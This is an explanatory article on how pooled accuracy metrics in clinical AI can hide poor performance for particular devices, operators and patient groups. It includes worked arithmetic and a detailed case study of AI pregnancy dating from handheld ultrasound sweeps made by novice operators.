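# Subgroup performance gaps in clinical AI: how pooled accuracy can hide failures for low-cost devices, novice users and patient groups

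## What pooled accuracy measures and how it can hide a failing group

Clinical AI tools are programs that take data about a patient, often an image, and return a finding, a risk score or a measurement for a health worker to act on. Some check chest X-rays for tuberculosis or photographs of the retina for eye disease; others estimate the age of a pregnancy from an ultrasound recording. Developers and hospitals test a tool on patients whose true condition they know and count how often it is right. They usually publish a pooled metric, which is one performance figure for all the test cases, whatever group they come from.

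A pooled metric describes the average case in the test set, and the people a tool is meant for may be quite different from that average. A tool's intended use is the maker's statement of who should use it, with what equipment, on which patients and for what decision. A tool intended for rural clinics with low-cost handheld scanners may have been tested mostly in teaching hospitals. A subgroup is a set of test cases that share an attribute of the patient, the device or the user. A performance gap is a difference in some metric between one subgroup and another, or between a subgroup and a required standard. Finding one takes a disaggregated evaluation, which computes and reports performance separately for each group. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which 90 of 100 test cases come from group A and 10 from group B. A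 system that is right on every group A case and wrong on every group B case still has an accuracy of 90%.

Readers seldom see results broken down by subgroup. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) found 545 published validation studies of commercial radiology products. Of these, 392 described their patients by sex, age or race/ethnicity, but only 77 gave both the size of such groups and the product's performance in them. For approved products in Japan, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no results by age, sex or ethnicity, and results by scanner maker for only three products, 15% of those it covered.

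### From the patient to the decision

A single visit to an eye-screening clinic includes every step where an error can occur. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and this damage (diabetic retinopathy) can cause blindness if untreated. Screening programmes therefore photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and refer those with signs of disease to a specialist. An AI tool can read the photograph during the visit.

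The quality of the picture depends on the patient, the operator and the camera. A cataract clouds the picture even when everything else is good. A nurse or technician has to aim and focus the camera and decide whether the picture is worth keeping. A novice, meaning a user with little or no prior training in the task, may keep a picture that an experienced photographer would retake. Tabletop cameras give the best images, according to *The Underutilized Ocular Fundus in Emergency Departments*, but they cost more, take up room and need a patient who can sit upright and still. Handheld and smartphone-based cameras are cheaper and can be used on a patient in bed.

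Software usually checks whether a picture is readable before the model reads it, and that check can fail too. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a study at a community health centre in Moga, India, human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes impossible to grade, including 21 with cataract. The AI rejected only 4 of the 50, none with cataract, and gave results for the other 46. An evaluator who drops unreadable pictures before scoring would miss this failure. Barocas and colleagues describe the same problem in face recognition, where a test that uses only pictures in which software has already found a face cannot count the faces it missed.

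The model then turns the picture into a score. If few of its training photographs came from handheld cameras, its scores for handheld pictures may be less reliable. A cut-off turns the score into "refer" or "do not refer", and a person follows or overrides that advice. Tests on stored images leave out that person's decision and how the operator used the camera on the day.

Three kinds of subgroup matter here. Patients in a patient subgroup share a characteristic such as age, sex, skin colour or stage of disease. A device subgroup contains the cases from one make or class of equipment, and a user subgroup contains the cases recorded by one kind of operator. The idea is older than clinical AI. *Adjusting for covariate effects on classification accuracy* (Janes and Pepe, 2009) lists the subject's characteristics, the test operator's expertise and the test procedure among the factors an evaluator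 may have to account for.

Researchers can compare devices or users on the same patient, for instance by photographing one eye with both a handheld and a tabletop camera, or by having a novice and an expert each take a picture. They can't do the same for patient attributes such as age, so a gap between patient subgroups nearly always comes from comparing different people, who may differ in other ways too. An intersectional subgroup combines two or more attributes, such as novice user and handheld device.

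### The basic measures

The examples below use invented numbers. Except where the table names another task, they concern a clinic that screens 1,000 people with diabetes, 100 of whom have retinopathy that needs referral.

| Term | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Reference standard | The best available determination of the truth, against which evaluators score the tool | Two specialists grade every photograph, and their agreed grade counts as the truth |
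| Base rate (prevalence) | The share of cases in a group that have the condition | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
| Threshold | The score above which the tool calls a case positive | Scores run from 0 to 1, and the tool flags anything above 0.5 |
| Sensitivity | The share of diseased people the tool flags | It flags 90 of the 100, or 90% |
| Specificity | The share of healthy people the tool clears | It clears 810 of the 900, or 90% |
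| AUC | The probability that a random diseased case gets a higher score than a random healthy one; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect | In 95 of 100 such random pairs the diseased eye scores higher: AUC 0.95 |
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | The average size of the error in a numerical estimate, ignoring its direction | Three pregnancy dates are off by +2, −4 and +3 days: MAE 3 days |
| Confidence interval | A range around an estimate that allows for the luck of the sample; a 95% method captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples | 90 of 100 gives a sensitivity of 90%, with an interval of about 83% to 94% |
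| Non-inferiority margin | The largest shortfall against the standard method that the investigators declared acceptable before the study | With a margin of 5 points, the whole interval for "tool minus specialist" must lie above −5 |

Choosing a threshold means accepting more of one kind of error to reduce the other. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* describes studies that aimed to let AI report normal X-rays without a radiologist and pushed sensitivity above 99%, but with specificities of 28% to 67%. A cut-off score also means little by itself. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond overall accuracy*, cite a South African comparison of 12 commercial tuberculosis products in which a cut-off of 0.5 gave sensitivities from below 50% to 89.1%, depending on the product.

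AUC does not depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing how well tools rank patients but insufficient for judging a tool in use. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* that two groups can have the same AUC but differ in both sensitivity and specificity if one group's scores run higher overall and everyone shares one threshold. Suppose handheld photographs all score a little lower than tabletop ones, whether or not the patient has the disease. The tool would still rank patients within the handheld group just as well, but more of that group's diseased patients would fall below the threshold.

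Reference standards deserve more scrutiny than they get. In tuberculosis screening, programmes often send sputum to the laboratory only when the X-ray or symptoms look suspicious, so nobody knows whether the other people screened have the disease. Chen and colleagues describe a survey in Lesotho where the estimated base rate changed from 0.83% to 2.72% depending on how the analysts treated people without a laboratory result, and the tool's apparent performance changed too. If one subgroup gets fewer confirmatory tests than another, a performance gap between them may appear or disappear for that reason alone.

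Accuracy estimates for small groups have wide confidence intervals. *Assessment of Correlation Between Diabetic Retinopathy and Metabolic Biomarkers Using Artificial Intelligence* repeats figures from an earlier validation of EyeCheckup, a retinal AI. EyeCheckup's sensitivity for more-than-mild retinopathy was 95.7% and 95.2% on two tabletop cameras and 90.5% on the Optomed Aurora, a handheld camera. On the Aurora, it detected the condition in 114 of the 126 patients who had it. The confidence interval for that sensitivity runs from 84.0% to 95.0%, so the true gap between the handheld and tabletop cameras could be large or close to zero.

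*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reported that sensitivity on Siemens X-ray machines was 5.7 points lower with the AI than with human readers, on a sample of 35, with an interval from −14.3 to 0. If the non-inferiority margin for this subgroup had been 5 points (an invented figure), the AI would not have met it, because the data are consistent with a shortfall of 14 points. The interval also reaches zero, so the data do not establish that the AI is worse. Summaries of subgroup tables often confuse failing to show non-inferiority with showing inferiority.

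### A pooled rate is a weighted average

Sensitivity, specificity, accuracy and mean absolute error (MAE) are averages over cases. The pooled figure is therefore the average of the group figures, weighted by each group's share of the cases. For sensitivity, that share is calculated among diseased patients only.

Suppose a retinal tool is tested on 1,000 diseased patients, 900 photographed with tabletop cameras and 100 with handhelds. Its sensitivity is 95% in the tabletop group and 70% in the handheld group. It therefore finds 855 + 70 = 925 patients, for a pooled sensitivity of 92.5%. If the tool performs the same on each device in a clinic that uses handhelds for 80% of diseased patients and tabletop cameras for the rest, its sensitivity there is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 95% = 75%. The clinic misses one diseased patient in four, although the pooled figure implied about one in thirteen.

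The weights therefore reflect which hospitals took part in the test and which cameras they owned, and may have nothing to do with the intended use. Recalculating the pooled figure for a different mix of cameras requires the two group figures, not just the 92.5%, and the result is valid only if those group figures hold in the new clinic.

How bad could a hidden group be? Walston and colleagues give a formula for the worst case, which assumes that every error falls in the one group:

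lowest possible group rate = 1 − (1 − pooled rate) ÷ (group's share of cases)

In the camera illustration, the lowest possible sensitivity on handhelds is 1 − 0.075 ÷ 0.10, or 25%, so a tool with a pooled sensitivity of 92.5% could miss three quarters of the diseased patients on those devices. For the chest X-ray tool Lunit INSIGHT CXR, the reported sensitivities averaged 84% and women made up 47% of the patients, which puts the floor for women at 66%. That figure is exact only if disease was equally common in both sexes, because the calculation should use women's share of the diseased patients. A group with 14% of the cases, the typical share of Asian patients in the review's datasets, could have a sensitivity of zero even when the pooled figure was just below 85%. These arithmetic limits show how little a pooled figure guarantees for a small group, but they are not evidence that any product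 comes near them.

Pooling can give some patients more weight than others. Tools that outline tumours on brain scans often get a Dice score, which measures how much the tool's outline overlaps an expert's. *MIRTO* (2026), an evaluation protocol for such tools, proves that the pooled Dice score is an average weighted by size. Large tumours dominate it, so a tool that does well on large tumours and badly on small ones gets a higher pooled score than the average of its scores for individual patients.

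The mix of patients can also affect how AI compares with clinicians. Across the evaluations in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, AI was more accurate than human practitioners, 81.7% against 77.8%. On patients from outside the country or city where the model was developed, AI scored 74.1% and practitioners 76.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A hospital in a new country that relied on the pooled comparison would therefore expect an advantage that the data from similar settings don't support.

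### Pooled AUC also compares patients across groups

A tool with an AUC of 0.60 in every group can have a different pooled AUC. AUC is calculated from pairs of patients, one diseased and one healthy, and when evaluators pool two groups, many pairs have one patient from each group.

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, gave a name to the AUC of such mixed pairs, the cross-group AUC or xAUC, and showed how the pooled figure splits up. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, write the split for any number of groups:

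pooled AUC = sum over all i and j of wᵢⱼ × AUCᵢⱼ

Here AUCᵢⱼ is the probability that a diseased patient from group i scores higher than a healthy patient from group j, and wᵢⱼ is group i's share of all diseased patients times group j's share of all healthy ones. When i and j are the same group, AUCᵢⱼ is that group's own AUC. Otherwise, it compares diseased patients from one group with healthy patients from another.

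An example with invented numbers shows the effect the cross terms can have. Devices A and B are each used to examine 100 patients. Device A is in a specialist hospital, where 80% of patients have the condition, and device B is in a community clinic, where 20% do. Within each device's group of patients, the tool ranks only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.60. For some technical reason, every score from device A is higher than every score from device B.

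| Diseased patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Correctly ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | 16% | 60% |
| B | B | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | 16% | 60% |
| A | B | 80 × 80 = 6,400 | 64% | 100% |
| B | A | 20 × 20 = 400 | 4% | 0% |

The pooled AUC is 0.16 × 0.60 + 0.16 × 0.60 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 0 = 0.83, which most readers would consider decent. Of that, 0.64 comes from the third row, which rewards the tool for distinguishing device A from device B. A program that ignored the patient and gave a score of 1 for device A and 0 for device B would reach 0.80.

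Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a model on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. The AUC was 0.931 on pooled test images, but 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave 0.861, because if one pneumonia image and one pneumonia-free image are drawn at random from the combined data, the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH about 73% of the time. The model could have used this difference, since a similar network identified the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time. On images from a third system, in Indiana, the AUC was 0.815.

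Pooling can also make a tool look worse than it is. If both invented devices have a base rate of 50% and everything else stays the same, each of the four kinds of pair makes up a quarter of the total. The two kinds that mix devices average out to one half, so the pooled AUC is 0.55, below the 0.60 in each device. With an AUC of 0.90 in each device, the pooled AUC would be 0.70. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, demonstrated both effects on simulated data from two study centres where a test was equally good but gave higher readings in one. The pooled curve was too optimistic when 36% of patients in one centre and 83% in the other were diseased, and too pessimistic when 50% were diseased in both. The direction of the error depends on the patient mix, so no rule of thumb corrects for it.

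Two groups can also have equal AUCs but different cross-group AUCs. Kallus and Zhou fitted a heart-disease risk score to data from the Framingham study and found an AUC of 0.768 among men and 0.768 among women. But the score ranked men who went on to develop the disease above women who did not 79.5% of the time, and ranked women who developed it above men who did not only 73.7% of the time. If a clinic used that score to decide whom to see first, women would lose places in the queue, and neither within-group AUC would show it. A pooled AUC of exactly 1 does force every within-group and cross-group AUC to be 1, as *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) points out, but a lower pooled AUC gives no such guarantee.

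Base rates that differ between devices can also harm a model during training. Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, built models to stage liver scarring from 460 MRI examinations on three scanners. In their pooled cross-validation, they split all the examinations into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, then rotated the parts, so the training data always included every scanner. On the scanner they label B2, one model reached an AUC of 0.726 for cirrhosis, the most advanced stage. When they trained it only on the other two scanners, its AUC on B2 fell to 0.171, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

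The cause was a software fault that had missed the liver and produced an empty crop in 115 examinations. On the two other scanners, 74 of the 93 empty crops came from patients with cirrhosis, so the model could learn to associate an empty crop with cirrhosis. None of the 22 empty crops on B2 came from patients with cirrhosis. When the training data included B2 examinations, the model could also learn that the association did not hold on that scanner, which hid the fault. Repairing the fault lowered the pooled-training AUC on B2 from 0.726 to 0.568, which means the fault had been inflating the score.

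Breaking the results down by scanner would not have revealed this fault, because the 0.726 was already a figure for one scanner and looked unremarkable. Keeping that scanner out of training exposed the fault. B2 contributed only 73 examinations, and the whole study rests on one dataset, but the fall is too large to be sampling noise. Pritha and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation. When they deliberately introduced 24 kinds of fault, a pooled ranking score moved by at most 0.013, while the score on a held-out scanner fell by as much as 0.090.

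### Accuracy moves with the base rate

Accuracy, the share of all cases the tool gets right, has a weakness of its own. It mixes sensitivity and specificity in proportions that the base rate sets:

accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95% everywhere. In a referral clinic with a base rate of 50%, its accuracy is 77.5%. In community screening with a base rate of 5%, its accuracy is 93.3%. The community figure is much higher, even though the tool misses four in ten diseased people in both places. A program that never flagged anyone would have an accuracy of 95% in the community.

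Real subgroups show the same pattern. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used an algorithm to search for groups on which an image classifier did badly. One of them, men with a high body-mass index, had an accuracy of 0.89, a specificity of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.10. Those figures imply that only about 7% of the men were ill, so the accuracy came almost entirely from the healthy men. The AUC in the group was 0.77, so the scores held some information about who was ill, but applying the threshold discarded most of it. The sensitivity is uncertain, with an interval from 0 to 0.20, but even 0.20 would be useless for screening.

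The opposite mistake is to read a difference in accuracy as a performance gap when only the base rates differ. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, tested a skin-lesion classifier on subgroups of patients and found significant differences in accuracy. They attributed these mainly to base rates because no AUC difference was significant. Their explanation is plausible, though in small groups only a large AUC difference would reach significance.

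Predictive values depend on the base rate even more. The positive predictive value is the share of a tool's positive calls that are right. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* covers four centres where the base rate of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) ranged from 4.3% to 32.9% and the positive predictive value from 14% to 89%. Sensitivity and specificity also varied between the centres, but the difference in base rates alone could produce most of this spread. A tool with a constant 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have a positive predictive value of 26% at the lowest base rate and 80% at the highest. The definitions of sensitivity and specificity don't involve the base rate, which is one reason to prefer them when comparing groups. Either can still shift if the patients with the disease in one place are at an earlier stage,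 or if those without it have other lung problems.

### Passing on each attribute does not mean passing on the combination

Results reported separately by user and by device can both look acceptable even when a particular combination of user and device fails. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) constructed an extreme example of this kind of problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. A classifier gives a positive result to all black men and white women and to nobody else. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, half of the men and half of the women get a positive result, as do half of the black people and half of the white people. The rates are therefore equal by sex and by race, although the rate in each combined group is either 0% or 100%.

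Clinical gaps are unlikely to be this neat, but pooled accuracy can still hide them. In the table below, which also uses invented numbers, the tool must have a sensitivity of at least 80%. Each cell shows how many of the diseased patients the tool found.

| | Tabletop camera | Handheld camera | Both cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert user | 380 of 400 (95%) | 270 of 300 (90%) | 650 of 700 (92.9%) |
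| Novice user | 180 of 200 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| All users | 560 of 600 (93.3%) | 330 of 400 (82.5%) | 890 of 1,000 (89%) |

The tool passes overall, for novices, and on handhelds, but when novices use handhelds it misses 40 patients in 100. The novice and handheld figures are also pooled, so the arithmetic of the camera example applies to them too. The novice figure is an average over cameras in which the easier tabletop cases have twice the weight of handheld cases, and the handheld figure is an average over users in which experts have three times the weight of novices.

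A reader also cannot work out the missing figure, because the totals in the last row and column and the number of patients in each cell are consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from 40% to 80% for novices with handhelds. Chen and colleagues make the same point about tuberculosis screening, where age, sex, HIV, earlier tuberculosis and country act together, and tables that show one variable at a time can conceal the groups that matter. The sensitivity for a combined group can only be found by counting results within that group. In a trial of AI pregnancy dating by ultrasound, it was the combined group that failed to meet the non-inferiority margin.

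## A worked case: dating pregnancies with handheld ultrasound and novice operators

The AI in that trial estimates gestational age, the number of weeks and days a pregnancy has lasted. Much of pregnancy care depends on it. Stringer, Pokaprakarn and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of an Integrated AI Tool to Estimate Gestational Age*, give as examples the timing of diabetes screening and some vaccines, whether to give drugs before a premature birth to protect the baby, and whether a complication justifies an early delivery. If a clinic believes a woman in labour is 36 weeks pregnant when she is really 32, her baby may go without those drugs.

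Clinics without ultrasound date a pregnancy from the woman's last period or with a tape measure laid over the womb. In women who were 14 to 27 weeks pregnant, Stringer and colleagues found an average error of 7.4 days using the last period and 7.1 days using the tape measure, compared with 3.0 days for specialist sonographers with good machines. The World Health Organization recommends a scan before 24 weeks for every pregnant woman, but up to half of women in developing countries get no ultrasound, according to *A mobile-optimized artificial intelligence system for gestational age and fetal malpresentation assessment* (Gomes, Vwalika and colleagues, 2022), the study in which the combined group missed the margin.

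### From a sweep to an age

Sonographers date a pregnancy by measuring the fetus, a method called biometry. They find standard views of the head, abdomen and thigh bone, freeze each image and measure it, and a formula converts the measurements into a gestational age. Learning to do this takes months of supervised practice. A handheld probe makes the equipment cheaper, but biometry still requires the same skill.

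In a blind sweep, the operator moves the probe along a fixed line over the abdomen and records whatever passes under it, without searching for anatomy. Operators usually make six sweeps of about ten seconds each, three up and down the abdomen and three across it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings*, a review, traces the use of AI on such recordings to Wolisso in Ethiopia. Health workers with minimal training made the sweeps there, and van den Heuvel and colleagues used neural networks to find the fetal head in the recordings and estimate its circumference.

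Sweeps are easy to teach, but operators can still do them badly. According to *Automated Quality Assessment of Blind Sweep Obstetric Ultrasound for Improved Diagnosis* (2026), it is plausible that minimally trained operators will depart from the protocol in ordinary clinics. A probe that drifts off its line or loses contact with the skin may record very little of the fetus.

The network that Gomes and colleagues built doesn't measure any part of the fetus. It takes short stretches of video and returns an age in days for each one, together with an estimate of its own uncertainty. The software then combines the ages, giving more weight to the stretches where the uncertainty is low:

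estimated age = sum of (wₖ × ageₖ) ÷ sum of wₖ, where wₖ = 1 ÷ varianceₖ

The variance is the model's estimate of its squared error for stretch k. Suppose one stretch shows the fetal head clearly and gives 150 days with a variance of 4, while another shows hardly any of the fetus and gives 160 days with a variance of 16. The weights are 0.25 and 0.0625, so the combined estimate is 152 days, whereas a simple average would give 155. A poor sweep therefore does limited harm, provided the model assigns it a high variance. On test videos, the error fell as the model's confidence rose, and Gomes and colleagues suggest using the same score to prompt an operator to repeat a sweep.

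### Four cells and a one-day margin

Gomes and colleagues, a team from Google Health, the University of Zambia and the University of North Carolina, trained the network only on recordings by sonographers before testing it on sweeps by novices. The novices were midwives in Zambia with eight hours of training in blind sweeps. Both groups used standard hospital machines and the Butterfly iQ, a low-cost handheld probe.

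A sonographer also dated each pregnancy by biometry on a standard machine, regardless of who did the sweeps. Each woman therefore had two estimates from the same visit, and the investigators compared both with the gestational age that clinicians had established earlier in the pregnancy. Before the study, they set a non-inferiority margin of 1.0 day, which allowed the AI's MAE to exceed biometry's by less than a day.

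| Who swept, and with what | Women | AI's MAE (days) | Biometry's MAE (days) | AI minus biometry (95% interval) | Whole interval below +1.0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonographer, standard device | 406 | 3.8 | 5.2 | −1.4 (−1.8 to −0.9) | Yes |
| Sonographer, handheld | 104 | 3.3 | 3.8 | −0.6 (−1.3 to 0.1) | Yes |
| Novice, standard device | 112 | 4.4 | 4.8 | −0.4 (−1.3 to 0.5) | Yes |
| Novice, handheld | 56 | 5.0 | 4.7 | +0.4 (−1.0 to 1.7) | No |

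Negative differences favour the AI. It did better than biometry in the first three cells and slightly worse in the last, where the interval extends past the margin. The last cell matters most because the system was meant to let lightly trained staff date pregnancies with cheap probes.

Both pooled results pass, and neither reveals the result in the last row. The difference was −0.6 days (−1.7 to 0.5) for all novices combined and −0.21 days (−0.87 to 0.44) for all handheld scans.

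The handheld result passes largely because sonographers scanned 104 of the 160 women (65%) in the two handheld cells. Weighting each cell's difference by its number of women gives −0.25 days, close to the published figure. For a clinic where only novices use the handheld, the best estimate is the +0.4 days in the last row.

The pooled novice figure of −0.6 days is lower than the figures in both novice cells, so it can't be a weighted average of them. Gomes and colleagues randomly drew one visit per woman separately for each analysis, so the pooled figure may rest on partly different visits. Whatever the reason, readers can't check the pooled figure and the cells against each other.

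These results don't prove that the AI is inferior when novices use handhelds. The interval for that cell runs from the AI being one day more accurate than the sonographer to 1.7 days less accurate. Fifty-six women are too few to narrow it further, and if the true difference is 0.4 days, a convincing test would need several hundred. Gomes and colleagues worded their criterion in terms of the MAE alone, and the estimate of 0.4 days meets it. But the usual rule is to judge by the interval, because an estimate can fall inside the margin by chance.

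They concluded that the system was non-inferior for novices and for low-cost devices, and that differences between devices had no clinically significant effect on it. They also acknowledged that the small sample made it hard to evaluate each subgroup individually. That caveat is correct and applies most strongly to the smallest subgroup, but it appears in the discussion section, while the abstract reports non-inferiority for novices without mentioning the device.

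The last cell in the table may be the worst because the losses from using a handheld and from having a novice operate it add up. Switching from a standard device to a handheld changes the AI's difference from biometry from −1.4 to −0.6 days for sonographers and from −0.4 to +0.4 days for novices, a loss of 0.8 days in both cases. Replacing a sonographer with a novice loses 1.0 day on either device. The AI started 1.4 days ahead of biometry, so it stayed ahead after either loss alone but not after both. With intervals this wide, such an exact match must be partly luck, but the figures can be explained without any special difficulty that arises only when novices use handhelds.

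### The same women on both devices

Among sonographers, the AI's MAE was 3.3 days on the handheld and 3.8 days on standard machines, but it would be wrong to conclude from this half-day difference in the table that the low-cost probe is better.

The two figures come from different sets of women. Usable handheld recordings became available late in the study, and only 104 of the 407 women in the sonographers' test set had them. Sonographers always did biometry on standard machines, so the choice of probe for the sweeps could not affect it, yet the biometry column shows an error of 5.2 days in the first row and 3.8 in the second. The pregnancies in the handheld group must have been easier to date, at least on the visits the investigators selected. Gomes and colleagues describe the women with handheld scans as representative of the whole set, but a difference of 1.4 days is hard to attribute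 to chance.

Comparing the two devices on the same women solves this problem. In the combined test sets, 155 women had sweeps with both. Whatever made a woman's pregnancy easy or hard to date affects both scans, so subtracting one error from the other removes its effect. The handheld's error was larger by 0.45 days, with an interval from 0.0 to 0.9.

In a regression on all the test data, the handheld was also less accurate, by 0.67 days (P = 0.001, meaning that a difference this large would be very unlikely if the devices were equally accurate). The regression adjusted for gestational age, the operator's training and the fact that some women had several scans.

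| Comparison | Error on handheld minus error on standard device (days) |
|---|---|
| Sonographers' MAEs, taken straight from the cells | −0.5 |
| The same cells, each measured against its own biometry | +0.8 |
| 155 women with scans on both devices | +0.45 |
| Regression on all the test data | +0.67 |

The handheld does better only in the crude comparison. It probably adds between half a day and a day of error, which would rarely change a clinical decision by itself but uses up half or more of a one-day margin before accounting for the operator's skill.

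### Novices in one country only

No similar pairing exists for the operators. Every novice in the test worked in Zambia, while the 407 women in the sonographers' test set were in the United States. The first and third rows of the table therefore differ in operator, country and group of women, and because of this study design, no later calculation can fully separate the effects of the three.

The reference standard also differed. American clinicians combined the date of the last period, any record of fertility treatment and early ultrasound measurements. In Zambia, where women often first came for care later in pregnancy, the investigators used only the first ultrasound. Dating is less accurate later in pregnancy, so the reference age may have been further off for the novices' patients.

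The average errors, which keep their direction, unlike the MAE, hint at this. For novices with handhelds, the AI was off by an average of 3.8 days in one direction. The biometry, which involved neither novices nor handhelds, was off by 3.4 days in the same direction. Much of the 5.0-day MAE in that cell may therefore reflect the reference standard, or fetuses whose growth doesn't match the standard formulas. This is a good reason to judge each cell by the difference from biometry, where a shared error partly cancels, and to distrust comparisons of raw MAEs between cells.

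The regression found no significant link between the type of operator and the size of the error (P = 0.119). Because operator type and country overlap so thoroughly, that result is weak evidence about novices. If using novices did increase the error, something that made the Zambian pregnancies easier to date could have hidden the increase, and the reverse is equally possible.

### The baby's position

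Gomes and colleagues used the same kind of video to test a second network, designed to detect malpresentation, in which the fetus is not lying head down. Malpresentation occurs in about 3–4% of pregnancies at term and makes birth more dangerous for mother and baby. The test covered 613 women in their third trimester, 65 of whom had a malpresentation according to a sonographer.

| Scans included | Women | Malpresentations | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
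|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard device | 598 | 65 | 0.980 | 95.4% | 97.7% |
| Handheld | 213 | 29 | 0.970 | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| Sonographer | 424 | 43 | 0.972 | 90.7% | 98.7% |
| Novice | 189 | 21 | 0.992 | 100% | 95.2% |

The network had a higher AUC with novices than with sonographers, and it found all 21 malpresentations in the novices' sweeps. With so few cases, the confidence interval for that sensitivity extends down to 83.9%. Specificity was lower with novices, whose sweeps led to false alarms for 4.8% of the women with a normally placed baby, compared with 1.3% for sonographers. Among 1,000 women at term, 35 of them with a malpresentation, those rates would produce about 46 false alarms with novices and 13 with sonographers. Each would mean a follow-up examination, which may involve a long journey for a woman in a remote district.

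If novices' scans generally received higher scores, the specificity would fall without harming the AUC. This shift would be the reverse of the one in the earlier example of handheld photographs. The country could explain the difference just as well as the operators could. The results for the baby's position are broken down by device and by operator, but not by the two together, so they lack an equivalent of the revealing fourth row for gestational age.

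### Larger tests of novices with handhelds

Few women in the study by Gomes and colleagues were scanned by a novice with a handheld device. Stringer and colleagues enrolled 400 women in Lusaka, Zambia, and Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and every AI estimate came from such a scan. The novices had no previous ultrasound training and received one day of it for the study, half of it spent practising on patients. Instead of Google's network, the study used an AI model that Pokaprakarn and colleagues had developed with 4,695 volunteers, as described in *AI Estimation of Gestational Age from Blind Ultrasound Sweeps in Low-Resource Settings* (2022).

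Several features of the tool made the novice's job easier. The operator first measured the height of the womb and typed it in, and the software used it to choose the probe's settings and the number of sweeps. An animation showed how to move the probe. If the sweeps fell below a quality threshold, the software made the operator repeat them. The reference standard was also better than in the earlier study, because sonographers in both countries had measured the length of the embryo in the first trimester.

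In the main comparison, which covered women at 14 to 27 weeks, the AI's MAE was 3.2 days and biometry's was 3.0 days. The difference was well within the investigators' equivalence margin of 2 days either way. Its upper limit of 0.45 days would also have met the stricter 1.0-day margin of Gomes and colleagues. The tool produced no estimate for one of the 400 women.

| Group | Women | AI minus biometry, in days (95% interval) |
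|---|---|---|
| 14–27 weeks, all | 399 | 0.16 (−0.14 to 0.45) |
| 14–27 weeks, Zambia | 199 | −0.18 (−0.56 to 0.20) |
| 14–27 weeks, North Carolina | 200 | 0.49 (0.05 to 0.94) |
| 14–27 weeks, BMI of 30 or more | 97 | 0.70 (0.07 to 1.33) |
| 28–36 weeks | 359 | −1.06 (−1.72 to −0.40) |
| 37–40 weeks | 175 | 2.43 (1.19 to 3.68) |

Stringer and colleagues describe the results as consistent across countries and in women with a high body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height). That is fair under their 2-day margin, but the group with a BMI of 30 or more would not have passed with a 1-day margin, so whether this group counts as a success depends on the margin the investigators chose. They did not run statistical tests within the subgroups or adjust for examining several of them, which is a reason to treat the 0.70 with caution. The women in North Carolina were also heavier on average than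 those in Zambia, so the two less favourable rows may reflect the same effect. The study did not include women with a BMI of 40 or more.

How much a 0.7-day gap matters depends on the alternative. Where nobody can do biometry, the alternative is the date of the last period, which was about four days less accurate than the tool over the whole group. In a North Carolina hospital, the alternative is a sonographer, who would probably do slightly better than the tool for heavier patients.

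The AI failed more clearly in late pregnancy. From 37 weeks on, it was off by 11.5 days on average, compared with 9.1 for biometry. Stringer and colleagues call this result inconclusive because the interval for the difference includes values both below and above 2 days. But the whole interval is above zero, so the AI was worse than biometry at this stage, and they advise against using the tool then. Pooling would have hidden the problem, because the AI was only 0.1 days worse than biometry when averaged over all 933 assessments in the three periods. Its advantage at 28 to 36 weeks cancels most of its shortfall at term.

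The study did not test the AI with a standard ultrasound machine or with a sonographer doing the sweeps, so it can't show how much accuracy better equipment or a trained operator would add. Enrolling more patients would not fill this gap. It matters little for deciding whether to use the tool in its intended setting, but it is important for deciding whether to spend money on training or better probes.

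Google's own network has since had a larger test, published in *JAMA Network Open* in July 2026 by Angelica Willis, who had worked on the 2022 study, and colleagues. According to AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age*, operators with no ultrasound experience scanned 192 women in Chicago and 193 in Nairobi, all between 16 and 36 weeks pregnant. The study kept the 1-day margin, and the AI met it, with an MAE of 4.2 days against 4.5 for standard clinical assessment. Northwestern University's *Teaching AI to read fetal ultrasound* (2022) described a plan with Google Health for amateurs to collect data in Chicago using low-cost handheld probes. If the published study used such probes, all 385 women belong in the subgroup scanned by novices with low-cost devices, which previously had 56.

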